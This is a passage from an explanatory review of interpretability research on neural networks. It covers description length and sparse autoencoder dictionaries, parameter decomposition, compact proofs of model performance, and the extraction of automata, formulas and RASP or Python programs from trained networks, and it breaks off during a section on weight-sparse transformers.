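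They recommend studying the architecture, the learning rule and the objective, which people can state briefly. They allow that someone may one day find a compact description of a trained network, but they say a useful one would have to let a programmer write an equally capable network directly, without training.

### Facts and procedures

Go and balloons resist compression for different reasons. Perfect play in Go has a very short description, which consists of the rules and an instruction to search every possible continuation. The search would take far too long to run, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. AlphaGo Zero, a program from 2017, learned Go entirely by playing against itself, so if the training run were exactly repeatable, its training code and random starting numbers would completely describe its weights. Go lacks a short description that people can use. The argument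 is much stronger for the facts about balloons, because they have no short description even for someone with unlimited time.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests whether language models show the same difference. A founding year is a typical incompressible fact. General knowledge might narrow it to a range of about 500 years, but choosing among those still takes about 9 bits. Li collected 1,400 questions about such facts, from famous to very obscure, and removed those whose answers a model could calculate. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score.

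Li then compared 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Other researchers had found that capability per parameter doubled about every 3.5 months on ordinary benchmarks, which depend heavily on reasoning and following instructions. At that rate, models of a fixed size would have gained 1.29 percentage points a month on factual questions. They actually gained 0.13 points, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Better training has evidently reduced the number of parameters needed for skills much more than the number needed for facts.

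The evidence is less certain than these figures suggest. Li sorted the questions by difficulty using six models of increasing size, and dropped questions that a larger model missed after a smaller one had answered correctly. This filtering builds in some of the relation between score and size. Refusals also lower a model's score, even when the model has stored the answer. The top of the interval is still consistent with factual knowledge per parameter doubling about every 14 months. The results show how slowly developers have improved the storage of facts, but they don't prove that there is a limit.

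A network may still be explainable even if it stores a long list of facts. People can use an encyclopedia without being able to summarise it, because they can look things up. If a model retrieves the capitals of all countries in roughly the same way, one account of the retrieval could cover them all, and only the list of capitals would be long. Image recognition is harder to explain, because recognising a cat is not a matter of looking up a single fact or, as far as anyone knows, following a short procedure.

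A short procedure can also have a long implementation, so the shortest description of a network's behaviour can be useless for explaining how the network works. For example, the expression (a+b)%113 exactly describes the answers of a network that has learned modular addition, but it does not reveal the sines and cosines that Nanda and colleagues found inside one such network.

### Understanding as a matter of degree

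Lillicrap and Kording think that, so far at least, meaningful understanding requires a compact description. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld also ties understanding to compression, but his account is more hopeful. He holds that people understand something better when they can generate more information about it from the same amount of memorised information, according to the summary in *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence* (Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues, 2024).

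Someone who knows the addition rule but not the 100 exceptions can generate over 99% of the table, and on this view understands it very well. By the same account, incompressible facts limit how well anyone can understand a language model, but every regularity researchers find is still progress. They may not find enough regularities to predict what matters. For example, a rule that covers 99% of cases won't predict dangerous behavior that occurs only in the other 1%.

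### Choosing a dictionary by its length

Description length also gives researchers something to minimise. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, use it to choose among sparse autoencoders, which otherwise have no natural dictionary size. They treat the autoencoder as a code for sending a network's activations to a friend. If L0 entries are active out of D, and the strength of each takes B bits, the message takes at most about

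L0 × (B + log2 D) bits

because the sender must state which entries are active and how strongly. They compare three ways to send one token's activations from GPT-2, with B = 7:

| Code | Active entries | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 768 | none needed | 5,376 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257^128 | 2,006 |

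For the last row, Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits because they multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The corrected figure makes this code shorter than the raw activations instead of far longer, though the autoencoder's code is still the shortest. But the comparison favours the autoencoder, because its code discards 7% of the variance and the other two discard none.

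The friend also needs the dictionary, which is the L(model) part of the total. At 7 bits per number, 25,000 entries of 768 numbers take about 134 million bits. The autoencoder saves 3,971 bits per token, so its savings exceed the size of its dictionary after about 34,000 tokens. The dictionary in the last row could never save enough bits to offset its own size.

Counting bits can also show when a dictionary should have a separate entry for a combination of concepts. Suppose concepts A and B each occur in 10% of inputs. A dictionary could have two entries, A and B, or three: "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-entry dictionary always has fewer active entries on average, so it is better by the usual standard of sparsity. But which dictionary needs fewer bits depends on how often A and B occur together.

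| Share of inputs with both | Active entries: two-entry, three-entry dictionary | Bits: two-entry, three-entry dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20, 0.19 | 0.94, 0.95 |
| 9% (nearly always together) | 0.20, 0.11 | 0.94, 0.60 |

The third entry is worth having when the concepts nearly always occur together, but when they are independent, it only makes the description slightly longer.

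Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and compared autoencoders that reconstructed the images equally well. The sparsest had entries that looked like whole digits from the data, and the least sparse had small fragments. The shortest description came from an autoencoder in between, whose entries looked like pen strokes and could be used in several digits. The result is encouraging, but people already know that digits consist of strokes. The entries for a language model are harder to judge because nobody has a list in advance of what they should be.

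### Splitting the parameters

A short description of a network's activations doesn't explain the parameters that produce them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposes applying the same principle to the parameters. The aim is to split them into components that add up to the original parameters, such that each component is as simple as possible and each input needs only a few. For example, if a network stores "the sky is blue" in many neurons across several layers, there should be one component that it needs only for questions about the sky's colour.

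A table of four weights shows the idea. It is the sum of two components:

[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

The semicolons separate rows. For the input (1, 1), the first component gives (4, 4) and the second gives (0, 0). For the input (1, −1), the first gives (0, 0) and the second gives (2, −2). Only one component contributes to the output in each case, even though all four original weights are used in both calculations.

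Braun and colleagues' method worked on toy models with known mechanisms, including the toy model of superposition. It required too much computation for much else, because every component was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced these components with subcomponents that each belong to a single weight matrix. Each subcomponent reads one direction and writes one direction, like the two in the example. A trained function estimates the importance g of each subcomponent for each input, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1. An unimportant subcomponent can therefore be set anywhere from fully off to fully on, and the output should stay the same.

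This stricter test rules out decompositions that reproduce every answer without explaining anything. For example, a decomposition could have a separate component for every training example, built to give the right output on that example with all the others switched off. It would fail the test because the unneeded components may be on in any combination, and the ones built for other examples will make the output wrong.

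Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied the method to GPT-2 small, but only for two sentences, about the sports of Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods. They found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing one of them, in the first MLP layer, made "golf" much less likely for Woods, but the model still named Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete. But a decomposition that has to reproduce just two sentences can leave out nearly everything else the model does.

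Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, went on to decompose a language model over its general training text. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and they left only the token tables out. Their objective is a weighted sum of five penalties:

- the change in the output when an adversary chooses how far to switch off the unneeded subcomponents
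- the same change when the choice is random
- the total importance of the subcomponents, which keeps the number needed for each input small
- an extra penalty on subcomponents that many inputs need, which discourages combining unrelated jobs in one
- the difference between the sum of the subcomponents and the original weights

Bushnaq and colleagues ended up with 9,972 subcomponents in use, of which the model needs an average of 205 for each token. Many have a recognisable role, and in the attention layers they typically span several heads. The researchers also changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing one subcomponent by hand, which is good evidence that they understood what it does.

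It is less clear that this is a short description of the whole network. Each subcomponent consists of two vectors, with 1,536 or 3,840 numbers in all, depending on the matrix. All 9,972 together take between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with about 28 million parameters outside the token tables. The method does shorten the description of the calculation for each token, which takes 205 subcomponents, or between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers.

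Using only the subcomponents judged necessary also raises the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, about what the original model achieved after 8% to 12% of its training. Protection against an adversary is limited too. After the adversary searched for a harmful combination for 20 steps, the divergence between the two models' predictions (zero if they are identical) was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete protection is desirable, because an adversary can exploit faint noise in parts that hardly matter, but they don't know how much protection is enough.

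In tests on the MLP layers, the method needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same accuracy. That advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both for the same objective. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* said the method would also struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if every token used all of them.

In their May announcement, narrated on LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the researchers call the approach more or less ready for models people care about. Nobody has yet shown that it works on such a model. A model with a trillion parameters is about 15,000 times as large as the one they decomposed.

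### When a better explanation gives a shorter proof

Compression can also test an explanation that researchers already have. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Running a model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves its accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works.

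A proof can skip most of this work if it uses the model's mechanism. The single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually wins. The proof has to assume the worst case for everything this explanation leaves out, so it gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
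|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the model's paths separately and try fewer cases | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention grows with the size of a number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up the parts | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first and loses fewer than five percentage points. The third uses more of the explanation and is shorter still, but its guarantee is much weaker because the explanation is only approximately true. The last two rows show that proofs of the same length can give very different guarantees. Gross and colleagues also found that, for proofs of a fixed length, models that matched the explanation more closely had better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it can score any causal explanation on both accuracy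 and simplicity.

The main obstacle is noise, the small differences between each matrix in the model and the simple version in the explanation. In practice these errors mostly don't build up, but nobody has a short account of why, so a proof must allow for the worst combination. For one part of the model, this made the proven bound on the error orders of magnitude larger than the real error. These models had only one layer and no MLP, and the problem is likely to get worse with more layers.

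Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the approach to an MLP layer, in a network that adds modulo 59 by the "pizza" algorithm. Earlier researchers had established what the layer computes by trying inputs, but not how its 512 neurons do it. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron acts like one thin rectangle under a curve, and that adding up the rectangles approximates an integral:

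∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a+b−c))

The integral runs over a full circle of angles φ, and each neuron supplies one angle. Apart from a factor that depends on a − b, the right-hand side is the score the network should give each possible answer c. One formula replaces a long list of neurons, and Yip and colleagues could prove a limit on the formula's error without running the network on every input. This was possible because the task has a neat mathematical structure, whereas for most of what a language model does, nobody knows of a formula to look for.

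*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves the more modest claim that a circuit in a vision model is minimal in one of several senses. Even a minimal circuit may be too large for anyone to understand.

### Why the shortest description can be hard to read

A ZIP file stores every word of a novel in well under half the space, but nobody can read the compressed text. The compression program replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones and gives common symbols shorter codes, so the meaning of each bit depends on what came before. Good compression also removes patterns that could help a reader start decoding the file, because any remaining pattern could be used to shorten it further.

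Web developers do something similar when they shorten a program before publishing it, deleting the comments and renaming a variable such as "monthly_interest_rate" to "r". The program runs exactly as before but is harder to understand. For a person, the longer name is worth the extra bits because it connects the program to something they already know. In the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, switching to another language changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits. That number can be negligible for a computer with a translator but far too large for a human reader.

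Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement to brevity, which they call independent additivity. People should be able to understand each entry by itself and then combine the explanations. Without this property, a reader of a dictionary with 25,000 entries might have to consider more than 312 million pairs. Lawrence and colleagues describe another standard, from the philosopher Henk de Regt, that people should be able to predict roughly what will happen without doing the exact calculation. The ZIP file fails both tests, and so do AlphaGo Zero's training code and random starting numbers. Someone could read every line of that code without learning why the program plays one move rather than another.

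Bushnaq and colleagues see a related problem in their own method. They want a short description of the computation on each input, including what the nonlinear functions do, but they minimise the length of the description of the parameters used for that input. Two subcomponents can each be simple and still interact in a complicated way when their outputs feed into the same neuron. Nobody has a general measure of how simple such a computation is, so for now the method has to rely on quantities that are easier to count.

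## Can a trained network be translated into rules, formulas or programs?

Researchers can try to write out a network's computation in a notation people already read, such as a table of rules, an equation or a few lines of Python. Programmers do something similar when they decompile a program whose source code they don't have. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (2026) explains that compiling discards most names, comments and information about data types, and turns loops and conditions into jumps between instructions. A neural network never had source code, so researchers first have to find out whether a short program can express anything it does.

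Most of the methods follow the same procedure. Researchers run the network on many inputs and record its activations. They look for a small number of distinct states, or for a part of the network that computes something simple, and translate what they find into symbols. Then they run the symbolic version and the network on new inputs and compare the answers.

### Finite automata from recurrent networks

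A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. Its only memory is a list of numbers, the hidden state, which it updates at every step. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but its only memory is which of a fixed set of states it is in. A table gives the next state for each pair of current state and symbol, and each state has an answer attached.

Take the question of whether a string of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. Exclusive-or network B, which computes the absolute difference between its inputs, can answer it if one of the inputs is its own previous output. Training rarely gives such exact numbers, so suppose that the update is slightly off:

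h_new = 0.9·|h − x| + 0.04

Here x is the next digit and h starts at 0. The network answers "odd" if the final h is above 0.5.

To extract an automaton, divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal intervals and treat each interval as a state. Start from h = 0, try both digits, and explore each new interval from the first value that falls in it. Only four intervals turn up:

| State | First value of h | After 0 | After 1 | Answer |
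|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0 to 0.1) | 0 | 0.04, state A | 0.94, state D | even |
| B (0.1 to 0.2) | 0.143 | 0.168, state B | 0.812, state C | even |
| C (0.8 to 0.9) | 0.886 | 0.837, state C | 0.143, state B | odd |
| D (0.9 to 1) | 0.94 | 0.886, state C | 0.094, state A | odd |

The last step is to minimise the automaton by merging states that give the same outputs for every further input. A and B both output "even", and from either one a 0 leads to an even state and a 1 leads to an odd state. C and D match in the same way. This leaves two states, "even" and "odd", where a 0 changes nothing and a 1 switches between them.

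This automaton agrees with the network on all 262,142 strings of up to 17 digits. But for a 1 followed by 17 zeros, h drifts down to 0.49 and the network answers "even". The automaton gives the correct answer, "odd", so it fails to predict the network's output.

Giles and colleagues were extracting automata by 1992, and Barez and colleagues liken that work to today's search for circuits. The version with equal intervals comes from a 1996 paper by Omlin and Giles, who demonstrated it on networks with eight hidden numbers. It scales poorly, because cutting each of 50 hidden numbers into just two intervals gives 2⁵⁰ regions, or about 10¹⁵. Other researchers grouped the hidden states with k-means instead, but they had to choose the number of groups in advance, and choosing too few merges states that the network treats differently.

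Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, avoid this choice. They use L*, a 1987 algorithm that builds an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether the target accepts a given string, which they answer by running the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, which string shows the error. No practical method is likely to answer the second question exactly, so they compare the proposal with a rough map of the network's hidden states, which begins as a single region. When the two disagree, they run the network on the strings in question. They then either give L* a counterexample, if the proposal was wrong, or divide a region of the map, if the map was too coarse.

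They tested the method on networks with up to 500 hidden numbers per layer, trained on random ten-state automata. Eight of the nine extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and average agreement with the networks was at least 99.8%, even on strings of 1,000 symbols. The older method, which used equal intervals, couldn't finish within 1,000 seconds on the same networks and often produced more than 60,000 states.

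Even a failed extraction can reveal a network's errors. Weiss and colleagues studied a network that had correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings as simple email addresses or not. They never extracted a usable automaton from it, and one with 134 states did little better than chance. But within seconds the search found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. They report finding such errors in many networks with perfect test scores.

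### Formulas from parts of a network

Discrete states are poorly suited to describing a network that works with continuous quantities such as distances and masses. For such networks, researchers use symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a table of numbers. A program combines variables, constants and operations such as addition and division into formulas, keeps the ones that fit best, changes them slightly and tests them again. The number of possible formulas grows so fast with the number of variables that the search is usually impractical for a whole network.

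In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues make it feasible to find formulas for a network by searching one part at a time. They simulated groups of particles under known force laws and trained a graph network to predict each particle's acceleration. In a graph network, a small network called the message function takes a pair of particles and outputs a list of numbers, called a message. The model adds up all the messages to one particle, and another small network turns the total into an acceleration. Newtonian physics has the same structure, since the forces on a particle add up to a total that determines its acceleration. If each small network had a billion candidate formulas, searching the two networks separately would cover two billion candidates, instead of the 10¹⁸ combinations in a joint search.

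This structure wasn't enough by itself. Cranmer and colleagues also had to limit how much the messages could contain. They tested four force laws in two and three dimensions, which makes eight cases:

| Limit on the messages | Laws recovered, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| None (100 numbers per message) | 0 |
| Penalty for departing from random noise | 4 |
| Penalty on the size of the numbers | 6 |
| As many numbers as there are dimensions | 8 |

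The unlimited networks often predicted about as well. For springs in two dimensions, their error was 0.047, compared with 0.046 for the networks limited to two numbers per message. But a network with 100 numbers per message can spread a force over them in countless ways. In two dimensions, a message of only two numbers has to be the force itself, apart from a change of axes.

For an inverse-square force in three dimensions, the search found

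message ≈ m₂ · (0.021·Δx − 0.077·Δy) / r³

where m₂ is the other particle's mass, r is the distance, and Δx and Δy are its parts along two axes. Since Δx/r³ is 1/r² times Δx/r, this is an inverse-square law with a direction. The coefficients look arbitrary because the network measures the force along a tilted axis, which the second small network can correct.

Cranmer and colleagues then tried to predict the density of matter around a clump of dark matter from the properties of nearby clumps, a problem with no known answer. The network used only one of its 100 message numbers, and symbolic regression produced a new formula. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one scientists had designed by hand.

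They also repeated the exercise without the densest fifth of the clumps, and found a formula of the same form.

| | Error on the training data | Error on the densest clumps |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula is more useful to an astronomer, but these errors show that it isn't a faithful translation of the network, because a faithful one would have failed as badly on the densest clumps. Cranmer and colleagues refitted the formula's constants to the data after extracting it, so the final formula depends on both the data and the network.

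### Recurrent networks into Python

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that translates a trained recurrent network into a complete Python program. The method first searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly. It then rewrites the weights in a simpler form that gives the same answers, for instance by changing the axes of the hidden state so that fewer numbers interact. When the task is to add the last five numbers in a list, the resulting program stores those numbers in five variables and adds them up. Code extracted without the simplification step is full of constants such as 198 and 483.

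Next, the method looks for whole numbers in the hidden state. Suppose one hidden number takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values are 0.2 + 1.5k for k = 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the hidden number probably encodes k. If the states form clusters and the number of clusters is a power of two, the method treats the states as bits. It then tabulates how these whole numbers or bits change at each step and searches for a short formula that produces the table.

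For the addition of two binary numbers, the hidden states form four clusters, which stand for two bits. With c and d as the next digit of each number, the extracted rule is

next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d>1

The symbol ^ means exclusive-or. The variable a is the digit to output and b is the digit to carry, so this is the column addition taught in schools, but in binary.

The method solved 32 of 62 tasks, including tracking whether a string has had an odd number of ones so far. The conditions were favourable, because Michaud and colleagues had dropped every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly. They give two main reasons for the failures. Sometimes the hidden states were too noisy or distorted, so a few entries in the table were wrong. In the table for the difference between two absolute values, a person could still see the rule, but the automatic search didn't find it. In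 other cases the network represented information as continuous quantities instead of discrete states, for example when the task was to output the most common digit so far.

### Transformers into programs

RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. "Select" and "aggregate" together represent an attention head, and element-wise operations represent an MLP layer. Researchers already knew how to turn RASP programs into transformers. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, do the reverse, turning transformers trained in the ordinary way into RASP programs. Their transformers have one to four layers and a residual stream with 16 to 256 dimensions.

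They first write the whole model as a program. This translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace the rescaling step in each block. The program's variables are readable because they hold tokens or positions rather than arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream. But the program needs a separate variable for every path through the model, so its length grows very quickly with depth. When the task is to find the most frequent symbol in a string, the program has 56 lines for a one-layer model and 16,201,616 for a four-layer model.

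They then remove everything that hardly affects the output and, where they can, replace the remaining tables of weights with simple named operations. Both models reduce to the same three-line program, which computes the share of each symbol, uses the shares as scores, and turns the scores into a prediction. For the string "b a b c", the shares are 0.25 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.25 for c, so the prediction is b.

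To copy a list without repeated items, the program records at each position the item that came before it. It then finds the position whose recorded item matches the one just written, and copies the item at that position. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the model has just written 23, the program finds the position after 23 and copies the 6. These instructions work for a list of any length, whereas a circuit would need separate connections for every place where the match might be.

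Huang and colleagues count a translation as successful if the program's output matches the model's at every scored position in at least 90% of test inputs. They trained on inputs of up to about 50 tokens, tested on inputs of up to 150, and for each task considered the model that performed best on the longer inputs.

| Tasks | Coped with longer inputs | Of these, translated | Didn't cope | Of these, translated |
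|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

One of the failures was parity. The four-layer transformer got 94% of the shorter strings right but only 63% to 68% of the longer ones, so it hadn't learned the rule, and there was no two-state procedure to extract. High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model can be translated, either. Six models were perfect or nearly perfect at the training lengths but failed on longer inputs. For three of these, translation failed even when Huang and colleagues tested only the lengths at which the models did well.

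Translation into a program can also reconcile some of the differences between circuits. Huang and colleagues trained ten models on the most-frequent-symbol task from different random starting points and found seven different circuits but only one program. When the task was copying text in which pairs of symbols never repeat, all ten models learned it, but only seven could be translated, and these gave four different programs.

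In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) think overlapping features make standard transformers too hard to translate into programs, so they train a different kind. In their Discrete Transformer, every intermediate result is a separate number, and training gradually forces each attention head to pick a single position. The extracted Python programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers, and closely matched five more with continuous quantities. But the researchers had left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express, such as recognising palindromes.

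### The same answers by different steps

A program can match a network's answers without describing how the network gets them. L* is meant to find the smallest automaton that accepts the same strings as the network, so two networks that accept the same strings should lead to the same automaton, however differently they work inside. The programs of Michaud and colleagues are closer to the mechanism, because their variables correspond to clusters in the network's hidden states. But the labels for those clusters are chosen partly for convenience. With four clusters, the method tries all 24 ways of labelling them with two bits and keeps the labels that give the shortest program.

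Simplifying a program can also remove the mechanism from it. One Discrete Transformer computes the exclusive-or of the last two bits, x and y. The extracted code simplifies to

x + y − 2xy

which gives 1 when exactly one bit is 1. Before simplification, the code shows two attention heads that both fetch the previous bit. The formula is easier to understand, but someone who relied on it would expect that switching off one head removes the previous bit, when the other head still supplies it.

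In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to give the larger of the last two numbers, x and y. It normally calculated y + ReLU(x − y). When they removed the parts that do arithmetic and retrained it, the model learned to point an attention head at the larger number and copy it. Both versions give the same answers, but they would probably fail in different ways.

Huang and colleagues have better evidence about mechanism because their programs begin as exact rewritings of the model and lose only parts that experiments show to be unimportant. Still, a program that passes at 90% may be wrong about one input in ten.

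For some purposes the mechanism doesn't matter. Michaud and colleagues used the verification tool Dafny to prove that their extracted program adds any two binary numbers correctly. An engineer could use that program in place of the network, but if the network stays in use, the proof doesn't cover its behavior on inputs where the two differ.

### What stands in the way of larger models

All these successes involve either small networks that do one task with a known, tidy solution or scientific problems with a built-in structure. Large language models lack these advantages. They store continuous quantities in overlapping directions, so their activations may have no clear gaps separating them into states. If researchers divide the activations anyway, small errors can build up over many steps, as they did in the parity network.

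The starting program would also be enormous. The formula that gives 16 million lines for a model with four layers of four heads gives about 6 × 10³² for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Huang and colleagues avoid writing out the full program by removing whole groups of lines at a time. But this helps only if the model depends on a small part of the program, and most of the models that failed on longer inputs did not.

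Even a perfect translation would have to include everything the model has memorised. Allen-Zhu and Li measured 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, so the facts in a model with 7 billion parameters could fill 35 million lines of 50 characters each. The translation would also need a vast number of exceptions and slight preferences about grammar, style and meaning, which are harder to look up than a country's capital or a person's birth date.

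Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple RASP program could express a whole language model, because the training text is so varied. They think it more plausible that language models contain short programs for particular tasks. There is some evidence for this, since researchers have found attention heads in real language models that carry out the same copying procedure. Huang and colleagues haven't yet tried to extract such a program from a language model.

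## Can a network be trained so that people can read it?

Ordinary training rewards a network for accurate predictions, whether or not anyone could translate the trained network into a program. Developers can require readability from the start by choosing a simpler kind of model or restricting what a network can do as it learns.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions such as bail and parole should rest on models people can read, rather than on unreadable ones with explanations added afterwards. An explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere. Even an explanation that closely matches a model's predictions can give the wrong reasons for them. For example, if a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record alone, an explanation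 based on race could still agree with most of its predictions, because race correlates with both.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use and that requires more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County in Florida, this list was about as accurate:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
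- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A computer found the list by minimising

share of errors + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. A short list also makes clerical mistakes less likely. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error, compared with 3% for a form with three entries.

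However, COMPAS is weak evidence about neural networks. As Rudin points out, experts designed it by hand, and people could probably read it if its owner published it. The inputs in this example, such as prior offences, are also meaningful on their own, and Rudin's claim that simple models are usually as accurate as complex ones is mainly about such data. A photograph's inputs are pixels, and a rule about the brightness of a single pixel would explain nothing. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) concludes that some of the recognised readable models can't be applied directly to images and text.

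*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) replies that interpretable models can solve even the hardest benchmarks in computer vision. But Rudin uses "interpretable" for a spectrum of models, from fully transparent ones to ones with only light constraints on their form, so a vision model can qualify without being nearly as simple as a list of three rules. For language, researchers have mostly kept the neural network and tried to make parts of it readable.

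### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while holding nearly all the weights at zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. They gradually kept fewer, until about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

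They looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as ending a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes (neurons and individual channels of the attention heads and residual stream) and nine connections, and works like this:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another neuron in that layer is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
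3. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. It therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

A second circuit provides better evidence, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict mistakes. The circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for two. In a text of 10 tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2. But in a text of 40 tokens, two give only 0.05, so they predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment caused the opposite mistake, where a flat list was treated as nested.

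Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ones without the forced zeros) that predicted code equally well. But a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. Larger sparse models were both better at prediction and easier to read, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect such models ever to match the best dense ones.

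They therefore tried to link sparse models to existing dense ones. They trained a four-layer sparse model alongside a four-layer dense model, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type from double to single and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the need to train a new model a downside of the approach, accepted because the approach makes the circuits so clean.

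### Whether the clean circuits are faithful

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and also found smaller circuits, clearly on two tasks and less so on a third. But the pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsense task, following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", a rule the model had no reason to have learned. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy on this task, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she".

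In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the right pronoun, in this case "him". Every sentence used for pruning named one man and one woman, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. Only matching the first name works when both people have the same gender. On such sentences, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero. Those circuits therefore used a method that the full model couldn't have been relying on.

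Drori blames the pruning rather than the sparse training. The test was also harsher than the original method, because Drori set the removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori suspects that averages would have given larger, more faithful circuits. A commenter on the post recommends switching off random or adversarially chosen parts, as parameter decomposition does, so that errors can't cancel out.

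In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study individual weights without choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, find the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule for where the weight matters. For one weight, the rule is that the current word is "import" or "from". They then test the rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't. A good rule applies to no more than half of all tokens, and restoring the weight there recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%.

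| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that holds up on new text |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, and this test doesn't depend on the pruning that Drori criticised. Still, at least 85% of the nonzero weights have no such rule, and a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Some weights may lack a rule because the rules can refer only to nearby tokens, so they can't express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person".

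### Limiting the active neurons

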